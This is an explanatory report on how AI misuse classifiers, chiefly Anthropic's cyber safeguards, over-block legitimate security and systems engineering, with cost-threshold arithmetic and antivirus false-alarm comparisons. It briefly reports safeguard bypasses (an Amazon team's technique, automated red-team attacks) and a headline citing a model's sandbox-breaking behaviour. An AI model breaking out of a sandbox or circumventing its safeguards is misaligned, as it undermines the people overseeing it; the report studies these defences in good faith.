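# How refusal policies misclassify unusual but legitimate security and systems research

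## What counts as a wrong refusal in security and systems work?

Companies that offer powerful AI models to the public also run misuse classifiers, which are automated systems that flag requests and answers that appear likely to help cause harm. In computer security, the concern is cyberattacks. Engineers who defend systems or write software close to the hardware often need the same help an attacker would want, so a classifier strict enough to stop attackers also blocks some of these engineers. Whether such a block is a mistake depends on what the company set out to block. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described in some detail what it intends to block.

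techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (19 November 2026) describes an everyday case. Its author, a senior product engineer, asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether the engineer's own project had any security problems that would be easy to fix. Claude Code found an oversight that a one-line change would fix, but when the engineer agreed to the change, a safeguard stopped the work. Anthropic grants exemptions, but applying meant waiting several business days, handing over an identity document and giving up any exemption from data retention. The engineer then used GLM 5.3, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run) hosted in the European Union. It confirmed the flaw, helped to repair it and checked the repair.

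In *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, a report for a German IT site, Cornelißen (2026) noted that the post had received more than 500 points on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Cornelißen also cautioned that the post describes one person's experience and does not name the Claude model involved. The omission matters because Anthropic's safeguards differ from model to model.

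### Refusals, fallbacks and errors

A refusal is any outcome in which the user does not get the requested help, whether the model declines or a classifier blocks the request. The interruption of the engineer's one-line fix was therefore a refusal. A fallback is a milder form of block, in which the company sends the request to a less capable model than the one the user chose.

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes how flagged requests are handled in Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and its successor Fable 5.1. When a classifier flags a request as offensive cybersecurity, Claude reruns it on the older Opus 4.8, shows a notice, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned automatic switching off, a blocked request pauses the conversation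 instead. Opus has its own safeguards and may block the request too.

The classifiers also check everything Fable reads, including files and web search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. This is a particular problem for security engineers, because the logs of a past intrusion may be full of the intruder's commands.

A false positive is a harmless request or file that the system treats as harmful. Matt Suiche, who works at the AI security start-up Tolmo, told TechCrunch that asking Fable to "write secure code", which is ordinary good practice, led to a downgrade to a weaker model (reported in The Context, 2026). Suiche suspected that keywords set off the block, though this is an outsider's guess. A false negative is a harmful request that the system treats as harmless, such as when a classifier lets a criminal get help with ransomware, software that locks a victim's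 files until the victim pays.

Both errors are hard to avoid because so much security work is dual-use, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders. A program's owner can scan it for flaws to repair, and an intruder can use the same scan to find ways in. The other kind of work at issue is low-level engineering, which is work close to the hardware or the operating system, such as writing drivers, firmware, boot code, debuggers, and compilers. Someone who writes a driver so that the operating system can send data through a new network card is doing low-level engineering and may have no interest in security.

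### What Anthropic's classifiers should block

In early July 2026, Anthropic published a four-category list of the cybersecurity activities that Fable 5's classifiers should and should not stop.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware; writing or debugging malware; defence evasion (getting past antivirus and monitoring software) | Block every request |
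| High-risk dual-use | Penetration testing (an agreed attempt to break into a system in order to test it); developing exploits (code that uses a software flaw to do something the system should not allow) | Block, until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
| Low-risk dual-use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find; testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but still block a large fraction |
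| Benign | Secure coding; debugging; malware reverse engineering (taking a malicious program apart to learn what it does) | Allow; any block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic put an activity in the prohibited category if it offers attackers far more than it offers defenders, is overtly criminal, or contributes to very great harm. It justified the high-risk category on the grounds that security professionals do this work every day, and that the work resembles an attack because it is meant to imitate one. Only who is doing the work, and with whose permission, separates a penetration tester from an intruder.

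Finding a flaw counts as high-risk if other widely available models would miss it, and low-risk if existing tools can already find it. Repairing a simple or already identified flaw is benign. These categories are awkward to apply because nobody can be sure how hard a flaw is to find until it has been found.

It also means that one engineer's routine work can fall into several categories. If the July list governed the model in the opening case, the question about easy security problems was low-risk dual-use and the one-line repair was benign. techtipsy also described Claude refusing to help determine whether published attack code could work against the engineer's own services. That request comes close to exploit development, which is high-risk.

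Anthropic's list omits most low-level engineering, including drivers, firmware and compilers, though it classes debugging and translating code into more secure languages as benign. The low-level items on the list are mostly attack tools and techniques: rootkits and bootkits (malware that hides in the operating system or in the code that starts it), hardware implants, and escapes from virtual machines. A developer of ordinary boot code therefore has no published category to point to.

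Some systems programmers will run into a classifier unrelated to cyberattacks. Fable 5 and 5.1 also fall back to a weaker model for a narrow set of tasks in the development of the most advanced AI models. Anthropic says these tasks include AI chip design and kernel development for certain non-standard chips (a kernel here is a small program that runs on the chip itself). A researcher trying something new on unusual hardware could lose access to the stronger model for that reason alone.

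Anthropic has changed at least one rule since July. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, users at every access level may now search source code for flaws. The *Cyber Verification Program*, an Anthropic help page updated in October about looser safeguards for users who prove their identity, confirms this for people's own code. The same page warns that classifiers may interrupt malware analysis, which seems inconsistent with the July classification of malware reverse engineering as benign.

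### Three complaints that sound alike

Engineers who say that a model wrongly refused them may mean any of three things. The classifier may have misread a request that the rules allow. The company may have blocked a harmless request on purpose, as a precaution. Or the rules may forbid work that professionals do lawfully. Each complaint calls for a different remedy, so it helps to know which one applies to a given refusal.

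Malware reverse engineering is the clearest example of misreading. Analysts take malicious programs apart to detect them and clean up after them, and Anthropic listed this work among the activities its classifiers are not intended to block. An analyst who gets a refusal can fairly object that the classifier failed by its makers' own standard, and a more accurate classifier would fix the problem. But Anthropic also expected its safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it deliberately blocks, to catch some benign work, and analysts were warned in October to expect interruptions. An analyst who is refused therefore can't tell whether the classifier made a mistake or the request fell within that margin.

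The classifier blocks penetration testing as a precaution. A tester who has a signed contract with the system's owner is asking for something harmless, but Anthropic wants the request blocked anyway "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors". Greater accuracy would not help this tester, because the classifier has identified the activity correctly but has no proof of the tester's identity and permission.

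The same complaint covers the researcher whose test of an encryption protocol falls within the classifiers' safety margin. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had set the classifiers to trigger on requests it knew were likely benign. It expected this to frustrate users but judged it worthwhile to make the model's other abilities widely available. One can dispute that judgement, but the classifiers are working as designed when they block such requests.

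Defence evasion shows why some defenders object to the rules themselves. A company that wants to know whether its antivirus software would notice a disguised intruder has to try disguising one. Anthropic conceded in July that defenders regularly use some of the techniques on its prohibited list, such as defence evasion. It prohibited them anyway because they can do great harm and often appear in real attacks, but left open the possibility of adding or removing items later. When a defender is refused help with such a technique, the classifier has applied the rule correctly, so greater accuracy or a smaller safety margin would not help. Anthropic would have to change the rule or make an exception for certain users.

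These distinctions affect how to read any statistic about errors. In the everyday sense, refusing a penetration tester who has a contract is a false positive, because the request was harmless and the system treated it as harmful. The system card for Fable 5.1 defines false positives more narrowly, as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which excludes this case. So Anthropic's report that Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at launch does not show whether lawful penetration testers are refused less often. In the same passage, the company announced a wider safety margin for the new model and said that its safeguards would still trigger more readily than those of Claude Opus 5. Anthropic has also used the term inconsistently, since in June it called the safety margin's deliberate blocks false positives too.

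### Permitted work that a classifier still blocks

The list of categories determines what Fable's classifiers stop. A separate usage policy covers what customers may do with any Anthropic product. Its current version took effect on 12 November 2026, and Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules.

Most of the computer security restrictions in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* depend on permission. Users may not look for or exploit flaws in a system without its owner's authorisation, or bypass authentication, endpoint protection or monitoring tools without authorisation. The prohibitions on creating malware and on denial-of-service attacks (flooding a service until it stops working) and the tools for them have no such condition. An exception to the whole section allows security research, testing and tool development on systems that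 users own or operate, or with the owner's authorisation. It also allows work within the scope of a bug bounty programme, under which an organisation pays outsiders to report flaws, or under a published vulnerability disclosure policy. All activity under the exception must comply with the law.

The engineer in the opening case was clearly within that exception. By the policy's wording, the exception also covers the company that tests its own antivirus software, even though the July list puts defence evasion under prohibited use. The complaint that the rules forbid lawful work is therefore much stronger against the classifier's categories than against the usage policy. An engineer can comply with the contract and still ask for something that Anthropic has decided its public models should not provide.

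Anthropic's policy acknowledges that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and it directs users whose work the cyber safeguards cover to the verification programme. Cornelißen attributed such blocks to the technology, because a filter cannot tell who owns a project and works only from requests that look like an attack. Whether a request violates the usage policy depends on ownership, authorisation and law, which are facts outside the conversation. The classifier has access only to the conversation, including any files and search results the model has read. A user's statement that they own the system is not enough to establish ownership, because an intruder could make the same claim.

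The policy bans the development of persistent, unauthorised remote access tools that operate below a system's normal security levels, and lists firmware modifications as an example. A server manufacturer may write firmware that also runs beneath the operating system and allows remote control, so that customers can administer their own servers. This work is lawful and the policy permits it. It differs from the banned tool because the server's owner has authorised the access, which the source code may not show.

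## How do AI misuse classifiers decide, and why do they block harmless requests on purpose?

Without proof of ownership or permission, a classifier can only estimate from the conversation how likely a request is to contribute to harm. Its developers have to decide how likely is too likely to allow. Anthropic has published enough about its system for outsiders to follow both the estimate and the decision.

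### From written rules to a block

Anthropic bases its classifiers on a "constitution", which *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes as a collection of rules that separate the content a classifier should block from the content it should allow. Developers train the classifier on examples prepared from those rules, so it sorts an unfamiliar request by its resemblance to those examples.

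The cyber classifiers follow the same general approach, but Anthropic described their training data slightly differently in its June system card for Fable 5. The company collected conversations that broke its cyber rules and modified them to resemble the jailbreaks (ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards) that worried it most. Automated attackers then generated more attacks, which Anthropic added over several rounds. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out over many steps, because these make large-scale abuse possible.

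Every step in that account adds harmful examples. Anthropic does not mention also collecting examples of unusual but harmless work, such as drivers or boot code. It may well have done so, since a classifier needs harmless examples too, but engineers outside the company can't tell how well those examples cover their work.

Once the model is in use, the check has two stages. First, a probe screens all traffic. A probe is a small classifier that looks for a learned pattern in the model's activations, which are the numbers a language model computes to represent the text it is processing. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and raises a flag if the total passes a set level. This takes little extra computation, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

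If the probe flags a conversation, the system passes it to a second classifier, a separate language model trained for this task. The system then uses the results from both to decide whether to block.

As a made-up example, suppose the probe flags 5% of harmless conversations and the second classifier wrongly confirms a fifth of those. The second classifier, which takes more compute, would run on only 5% of harmless conversations, and only 1% would be blocked. The drawback is that the second classifier never checks conversations the probe doesn't flag, so developers have a reason to make the probe err toward flagging.

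Because the system evaluates whole conversations, a block can come late. ExploitBench is a test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into exploits. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on it, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. That is a strong result against attacks that unfold slowly, but it also suggests that the same classifier could block a harmless project after the engineer has already put hours into it.

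What happens after a block depends on how the user reaches the model. In Anthropic's apps, the request falls back to a weaker Opus model. Programs that call Fable through the API, the company's interface for developers, by default receive only a refusal with a category label. To get a fallback, the developer has to write code for it or opt in to automatic fallback.

Anthropic admitted in the same system card that it had prioritized robustness and coverage so that it could launch Fable sooner. It postponed making blocks more precise until after the launch.

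### The safety margin as a cost decision

Putting coverage first is a judgement about how bad each kind of error is, and decision theory has a standard way to express it. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_fp how bad a false positive is (blocking a harmless request), and C_fn how bad a false negative is (answering a harmful one).

If the classifier blocks, it makes a mistake only when the request is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_fp. If it allows the request, the expected cost is p × C_fn. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

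p × C_fn > (1 − p) × C_fp

which rearranges to

p > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

The threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a wrong block:

| Cost of a miss compared with a wrong block | Block when p exceeds | Harmless requests per harmful one, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 |
| 9 times | 10% | 9 |
| 99 times | 1% | 99 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 999 |

In the last row, the classifier should block a request that has a 99.8% chance of being harmless, because the developers consider 999 wrong refusals acceptable if they stop one harmful request. The engineer who sent it will reasonably feel that the system has made an obvious mistake, even though it worked as the developers intended.

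The safety margin consists of requests like that one. Anthropic has not published how harmful it assumes each kind of error to be, so the ratio of 999 is only an illustration. Anthropic said in July that it can adjust the size of the margin, which here means moving the threshold. It also said that the margin overlaps considerably with low-risk dual-use work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems.

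When a classifier misses a harmful request, the added harm is whatever an attacker can do with Fable but not with Opus, since a blocked user of the app still gets Opus. For writing exploits, that difference is large. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards, on flaws in an outdated version of Firefox. It produced a full working exploit in 221 of 250 trials, while Opus 4.8, the fallback model, did so in 22. A company that expects criminals to seek out that ability has good reason to set a low threshold for blocking requests about exploit development.

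The fallback also makes a wrong block less harmful. The newsletter writer thezvi argued in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the practical alternative to Fable with safeguards was using Opus for everything, not using Fable without safeguards, and that an occasional fallback is a small loss by comparison.

That argument holds for someone who is only occasionally blocked. It is weaker for an engineer whose whole job falls inside the margin, who is interrupted and gets Opus most of the time. It does not apply to an API user without a fallback. thezvi also wanted Anthropic to block far fewer requests, arguing that the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

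The formula doesn't specify whose losses to count. Users bear most of the loss from a wrong block, while the company is held responsible when a harmful request gets through. A company that considered only its own losses would block more requests than its users would want.

It also treats p as fixed, as if nobody were trying to fool the classifier. Anthropic's reason for the margin assumes that people are trying. Many jailbreaks are narrow and shift the boundary only slightly. If the classifier blocks a wide band of harmless requests next to the harmful ones, a narrow jailbreak mostly unblocks requests from that band. By this reasoning, a request can be worth blocking because it resembles harmful ones, even if it is almost certainly innocent itself. The margin therefore blocks requests from people whose ordinary work most resembles an attacker's.

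### Why most blocks can be wrong

Harmful requests are probably rare, and for that reason alone, most of the requests a good classifier blocks can be harmless. In a hypothetical set of 1,000,000 requests, 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block 99 harmful requests and 9,999 harmless ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
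|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

The classifier correctly blocks 99 requests and wrongly blocks 9,999, so about 99% of the people it blocks have done nothing wrong. Catching the one harmful request it misses would add only one correct block, whereas halving the false-positive rate would spare about 5,000 harmless users. The classifier wrongly refuses 101 requests for each harmful one it stops, so it is worth running only if missing a harmful request is more than 101 times as bad as blocking a harmless one.

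In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson worked through this problem for intrusion detection, the automated search for signs of a break-in. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them from attacks. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, even a detector that caught every attack could raise false alarms on no more than about one in 100,000 harmless records. He concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system more than its ability to spot attacks does.

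False alarms are worse for AI users because a misuse classifier acts on its alarms immediately, whereas an intrusion detector sends its alarms to an analyst, who can dismiss the false ones.

A low average error rate can hide a high rate in a small group. In another invented case, a classifier receives a million harmless requests, 10,000 of them about low-level engineering. It blocks 4,000 (40%) of the low-level requests and 4,950 (0.5%) of the other 990,000. The company could truthfully publish an average of 0.9%, even though low-level engineers sent 1% of the requests and received about 45% of the blocks.

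A lower average block rate doesn't necessarily help the low-level engineers. If the developers halved the block rate for everyone else, the average would fall to 0.65%, but these engineers would be blocked as often as before.

### What the published block rates measure

When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic's early data showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure combines correct and mistaken blocks, and covers biology and other subjects as well as security, so it is not a false-positive rate. Most sessions probably had nothing to do with any of these subjects, so the figure is a poor guide to how often fallbacks affect people who work on them every day.

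It also counts sessions, while thezvi described the safeguards as firing on about 5% of queries. The two rates can differ greatly. If every session contained 20 requests and blocks occurred at random, a classifier that blocked only 0.26% of requests would interrupt 5% of sessions.

Some users had more requests blocked when Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension of more than two weeks. Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, which led to a brief US export order. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

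According to Anthropic, the original miss had done little harm, because Opus 4.8 and other less capable models could find the same flaws and an attacker gained nothing new. Security alone hardly seems to justify a fix that inconvenienced ordinary programmers. The decision makes more sense if the harm from a miss includes the government's reaction, which had just cut off every user's access to the model.

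Later in July, Anthropic loosened its restrictions and allowed everyone to use the new Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, because finding bugs is basic to writing secure software. It still blocked the same search in compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that programmers produce from source code. Attackers often have only the binary, while defenders usually have the source.

That is a sensible rule of thumb for a company checking its own web application. It suits low-level engineers less well, because hardware makers often ship drivers and firmware without source code, so someone maintaining an old device may have only the binary to examine. Anthropic acknowledged that people sometimes have innocent reasons for such a search and chose to block it anyway.

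The test results in the Opus 5 system card support the change for source code. With safeguards off, Opus 5 found at least a crash in 79.4% of targets in a set of open-source projects, and Mythos 5 did so in 80.0%. Mythos 5 was much better at exploitation, with 13 complete successes to 4 for Opus 5. Blocking Fable from searching source code protected very little once anyone could use Opus 5 to do it, and Anthropic lifted that block in Fable 5.1 too.

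For a more direct test of wrong blocks, described in the same system card, Anthropic sampled security-related sessions from two older Opus models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. Opus 5's classifiers blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5's did and still caught nearly the same share of harmful examples. If Anthropic had only raised the threshold for blocking, it would expect to miss more attacks, so this result suggests that clearer rules or better training also helped.

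The test is least reliable for the requests that a language model is most likely to misread, such as unusual projects. If the grading model mistakes an odd driver project for an attack, the project drops out of the defensive sample, and refusing it never counts as an error.

The largest published improvement came in biology. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. In August, after several weeks of work, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to set out harmless uses in detail. It asked internal and external experts for comments, then retrained the classifier on new data based on the revised rules. In Anthropic's testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, and it checked that the new classifier still generally stopped harmful and dual-use research.

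This is good evidence that rewriting the rules can remove many wrong refusals within weeks. But the gains went mostly to people with everyday questions, such as what a laboratory result means. Fable still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research. A similar effort in security could plausibly help someone writing an ordinary network driver, because the rules can describe that work, but it would help a penetration tester less, because they need to prove they have permission.

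Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) presented the September release as a step towards addressing customers' complaints about safeguards. In the system card, Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5 or the smaller Sonnet 5. Its classifiers also caught nearly every harmful example in Anthropic's test set.

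An outside test in that system card shows how such strictness can affect defenders. Gray Swan, an AI security company, used an automated attacker to put 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries to Fable 5.1. The attacker obtained useful information on only two, both dual-use. Anthropic can fairly count this as a success against attackers, but people also ask dual-use questions for legitimate reasons, and 98 of those 100 queries produced nothing useful. Real engineers asking plainly worded questions might have gotten useful answers more often, since Gray Swan's attacker was built to get past safeguards and may have looked suspicious as a result.

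The safeguards also affected work outside security. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the developer paddo (2026) pointed to Anthropic's own scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. Fable 5.1 scored about five points lower than Mythos 5.1, and a footnote attributed the difference to cyber safeguards. According to paddo, the tasks involved no security work. Because the two are the same model, the gap isolates the effect of the safeguards unusually well. Command-line work is also much closer to systems programming than most requests to AI models are.

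Blocks fell again in November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing, with cybersecurity blocks down about 60% and biology blocks down about 40%. Anthropic described the safeguards as just as robust as before, and the classifiers still stopped penetration testing and exploit generation.

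If the safeguards really are as robust, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably wrong ones. That would be a substantial improvement for security engineers in general, but low-level engineers may have benefited much less. In the invented case above, a 60% cut would leave 3,580 of the 8,950 blocks. If all of those fell on low-level requests, the block rate for that group would drop only from 40% to almost 36%. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish separate block rates for different kinds of work.

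### New safeguards for cryptography

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced on 5 December that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies are strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models do not help anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Neither company explained how the stronger safeguards would work or what they would block.

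The cost formula suggests that classifiers will probably block more harmless requests after the discovery. A new attack on a widely used encryption method could expose a vast number of systems at once, so missing a harmful request would do more damage, and the threshold for blocking falls. In July, Anthropic still classed testing encryption protocols for research as low-risk dual-use and expected to allow many such requests. The December statement leaves the future of that category unclear.

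Cryptography research is particularly hard for a classifier to judge, because researchers establish that a method is safe by trying to break it. As Anthropic and OpenAI wrote, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". A classifier might recognise that a student is attacking a cipher that the student designed and nobody else uses. It would have much more trouble with an academic who studies the methods everyone relies on, which are the ones that most need study.

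The companies also urged everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that are designed to withstand quantum computers and do not share the weaknesses. They plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. To make this change in a device's firmware, an engineer has to find every place where the code uses the old method, work out what depends on it and test the replacement. If the new safeguards have a wide margin, they could block some of the work that the companies want engineers to do quickly.

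## What does the antivirus record show about harmless software that looks malicious?

Most published error rates for AI safeguards come from the companies that run them. Antivirus products classify files in a similar way to how AI safeguards classify requests, and outsiders have been checking the antivirus products' mistakes for years. Anyone can rescan a file with the same product or a rival's and compare the results.

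### Four ways to judge a file

The oldest detection method is the signature, a pattern such as a distinctive run of bytes that an antivirus company extracts from a known malicious program. The company's product flags any file that contains it. *When Malware is Packin’ Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) describes signatures as accurate on close relatives of known malware but unable to keep up with the number of new samples. A signature produces a false positive when harmless software contains the same pattern. This can happen if a malware author and an honest developer used the same library, and the company built the signature from the library's code, mistaking it for the malware's own.

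Antivirus heuristics are rules of thumb that look for features and behaviour typical of malware, so they can catch malicious programs that nobody has seen before. A rule might treat watching keystrokes or reading another program's memory as a sign of malware. But a keyboard-shortcut tool has to watch keystrokes and a debugger has to read other programs' memory, so the rule can flag them too.

A learned model derives its rules from large collections of harmful and harmless files. It may use any feature that is more common in the harmful ones, whether or not that feature does any damage. Harmless programs that share the feature then look malicious.

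Reputation systems judge a file by its history, such as how many computers have it and who published it. They work well against malware that changes with every copy, because every copy is new. For the same reason, they can also flag a harmless program that an engineer has just compiled.

Reputation can also correct the other methods' mistakes, because a product can let through a file that its maker already knows to be harmless. That correction often depends on an internet connection. AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing laboratory, warned in its *Malware Protection Test* (2026) that false alarms can increase when a product is offline and cannot reach its allow-list, the maker's list of files considered safe. An engineer who works on an isolated machine, as malware analysts often do, may therefore see more false alarms.

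### What the 2026 tests found

In March 2026, AV-Comparatives tested 20 consumer products on Windows 11 with their default settings. It exposed each product to 10,000 malware samples and, separately, to a set of clean files, which it scanned and ran in the same way. AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026) names every clean software package that each product flagged. The average was 14 false alarms, but the products varied widely:

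| Product | Malware samples missed, out of 10,000 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky | 3 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 7 | 3 |
| Trend Micro | 91 | 8 |
| F-Secure | 2 | 19 |
| Malwarebytes | 41 | 23 |
| Panda | 83 | 54 |

Panda raised 27 times as many false alarms as Kaspersky and also missed far more malware, so good protection doesn't necessarily require many false alarms. Within a single product, stricter rules would normally catch more malware and flag more harmless files, but the comparison between products suggests that some vendors could reduce both false alarms and missed malware. Anthropic claimed in November that Fable 5.2 blocked far less while remaining just as robust, and the antivirus comparison makes that claim more plausible.

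The false-alarm counts do not give the chance that a product will flag any particular harmless program, because nobody has a complete collection of legitimate software to test against. AV-Comparatives therefore uses the counts to compare products on the same files.

Several of the flagged packages were developer tools. Six products flagged parts of RabbitMQ, which passes messages between programs. Four flagged a package called Pioasm, the name of Raspberry Pi's assembler for programming the input and output circuits on its microcontrollers. The list also includes games and office software, though, and it doesn't give the number of programs of each kind that passed. It is evidence that antivirus products sometimes flag low-level tools, but not that they flag them more often than other software.

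Some detection names suggest which method caused the false alarm. Of Malwarebytes' 23 false alarms, eight had names containing "Heuristic" and six had names referring to AI or machine learning. Panda labelled 52 of its 54 false alarms simply "Suspicious", which gives a developer almost no information about why the software was flagged.

#### How the test treats rare software

AV-Comparatives sorts wrongly flagged files into five levels by their estimated number of users. The levels range from files with probably fewer than a hundred users to files with hundreds of thousands or millions. If a file in the lowest level has a valid digital signature, which identifies its publisher, the laboratory moves it up one level because it considers signed files more important.

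The levels are only for information, so a false alarm on a program with 50 users adds as much to a product's total as one on a program with five million. The laboratory reasons that a faulty detection rule that flags a rare file today may flag a popular one tomorrow. It expects most false alarms to fall in the two lowest levels, because companies usually put very popular files on their allow-lists or quickly notice and fix any false alarms on them.

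A test that gives every program equal weight makes small groups, such as driver developers, harder to overlook than an average block rate taken over all users does.

The test has gaps. AV-Comparatives drops files that no longer seem to have any users, although it still sends them to the antivirus companies to fix. It also does not count "cracks, keygens, or other highly questionable tools" as false positives. Excluding cracks and keygens is reasonable because they help people use software without paying for it, but some security tools also look highly questionable to people who don't need them, and a test that excludes those tools would miss some of the hardest cases.

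Antivirus companies sometimes dispute the results. AV-Comparatives lists some of their excuses: the program was too new to be on the allow-list, few of the company's customers used it, or none had complained. It usually rejects these arguments, noting that if everyone applied them consistently, almost every clean program would count as malware at some point. Accepting any of these excuses would most affect new or specialised software.

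False alarms also hurt the companies, because AV-Comparatives lowers a product's award if it raises more than ten. Eight of the 20 products in the test received a lower award for this reason. F-Secure and TotalAV blocked the most malware but missed the top award after raising 19 false alarms each. AV-Comparatives' *Consumer Real-World Protection Test February-May 2026* (2026) also lowered awards for products with high false-alarm rates.

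A second laboratory, AV-TEST, also tests for false alarms. Its *Test Modules under Windows* places them under "usability", on the grounds that they can disrupt people's work as much as a malware attack can. The tests check whether products flag legitimate software as malicious or needlessly block any of several hundred popular websites.

### Packed programs and unfamiliar compilers

Packing a program means compressing or scrambling it so that its original code becomes readable only when the program runs. Malware authors do this to hide from antivirus products, while legitimate companies do it to protect their intellectual property and prevent unlicensed use. In one antivirus vendor's data from 2015 to 2018, about 75% of malicious files and as many as half of the harmless ones were packed.

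Aghakhani and colleagues tested whether machine-learning classifiers that examine files without running them could tell packed malware from packed harmless software, or simply treated packing as a sign of malware. They started with 85,984 Windows programs, discarded those on which their sources disagreed about whether the program was malicious, and had 50,724 left after further filtering. A classifier they trained on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs wrongly flagged 23.4% of packed harmless programs, compared with 2.6% of unpacked ones.

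Another experiment trained a classifier on harmless programs packed with one group of tools and malware packed with a different group, then swapped the groups for the test. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, far worse than guessing, because the classifier had learned to recognise the packing tools.

The researchers packed their programs with nine widely used tools. As they gradually added more packed harmless examples to the training set, the false-positive rate on packed programs fell from 99.76% to 16.03%. But when they left one tool at a time out of the training set, the false-positive rate on programs packed with that tool ranged from about 5% to 83%.

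They also tested six commercial engines, the parts of antivirus products that scan files, through VirusTotal. This is a website that checks an uploaded file with more than 70 engines and shows the result from each. All six used machine learning and, by their companies' or VirusTotal's account, judged files without running them. In February 2019, the researchers submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs for each packing tool. For Themida, a commercial tool that legitimate companies use, the results were:

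| Engine | Harmless packed programs flagged | Malicious packed programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.2% | 78.4% |
| 2 | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| 3 | 77.0% | 76.1% |
| 4 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 5 | 67.5% | 66.1% |
| 6 | 86.2% | 85.7% |

An antivirus alarm on these packed files was almost no help in judging whether the program was malicious. For each of the nine packing tools, the engines flagged between 67% and 92% of harmless programs, always within two percentage points of the share of malware they flagged. In a separate trial, the researchers used Themida to pack 613 of Microsoft's own programs from a fresh copy of Windows 10. More than ten antivirus engines flagged 564 of them.

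These rates are much worse than the March 2026 results, in which most products raised only a handful of false alarms. Products may have improved in the seven years between the tests, but the tests also measured different things. The 2019 test used packed files that the researchers had just created, so the files could not have been on any allow-list or had a record in any reputation system. AV-Comparatives used software that already had users. A developer's newly packed release is more like the 2019 test files.

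Engines on VirusTotal may also be more aggressive than the products people install. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) compared the VirusTotal and desktop versions of engines from 36 vendors. For 26 of them, the desktop version's alarms were more often correct, although most desktop versions also caught less malware.

The same researchers found a similar weakness when they used Themida and a related tool to scramble two harmless programs, a text editor and a sorting program, into 80 new files. About three-quarters of the engines on VirusTotal flagged at least one of the 80, and about a quarter flagged more than 70% of them. The engines raised almost no false alarms on 156 ordinary programs the researchers had compiled without scrambling. Since the 80 files came from only two programs, the exact percentages are less reliable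 than the contrast between scrambled and unscrambled files.

Correcting for this bias can create a new weakness. Games often protect themselves against cheating with techniques that malware also uses. Aghakhani and colleagues describe how Cylance, an antivirus company that relied on machine learning, had to choose between flagging many harmless games and being more lenient with files that resemble games. Outside researchers found that its leniency towards one game also let malware through. An AI company that loosened its rules for driver code would face a similar risk, since attackers could make their requests look like driver development.

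A program can also look strange to antivirus software because of its programming language. The developers of Go, a language created at Google, say on the project's website that antivirus software often reports Go programs as infected, especially on Windows, and that these reports are almost always false positives. They explain that Go programs have an unusual structure, which scanners encounter less often than the output of other languages. They advise users to report the error to the antivirus company.

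The Go developers offer this explanation without measurements, but it fits the packing experiments. It also suggests why a compiler can cause false alarms for developers who wrote nothing suspicious. Go normally includes its own supporting code in each finished program, so harmless and malicious Go programs share a lot of code. If a signature matches that shared code, or a learned model associates it with malware, antivirus software can flag harmless programs by unrelated developers.

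### When several products repeat a mistake

When several antivirus engines flag a harmless program, some of the detections may come from the same source. In 2010, the antivirus company Kaspersky described an experiment in which it created 20 harmless files, added false detections for ten of them to its own product, and uploaded all 20 to VirusTotal. Within about ten days, as many as 14 other companies' products were flagging the ten files.

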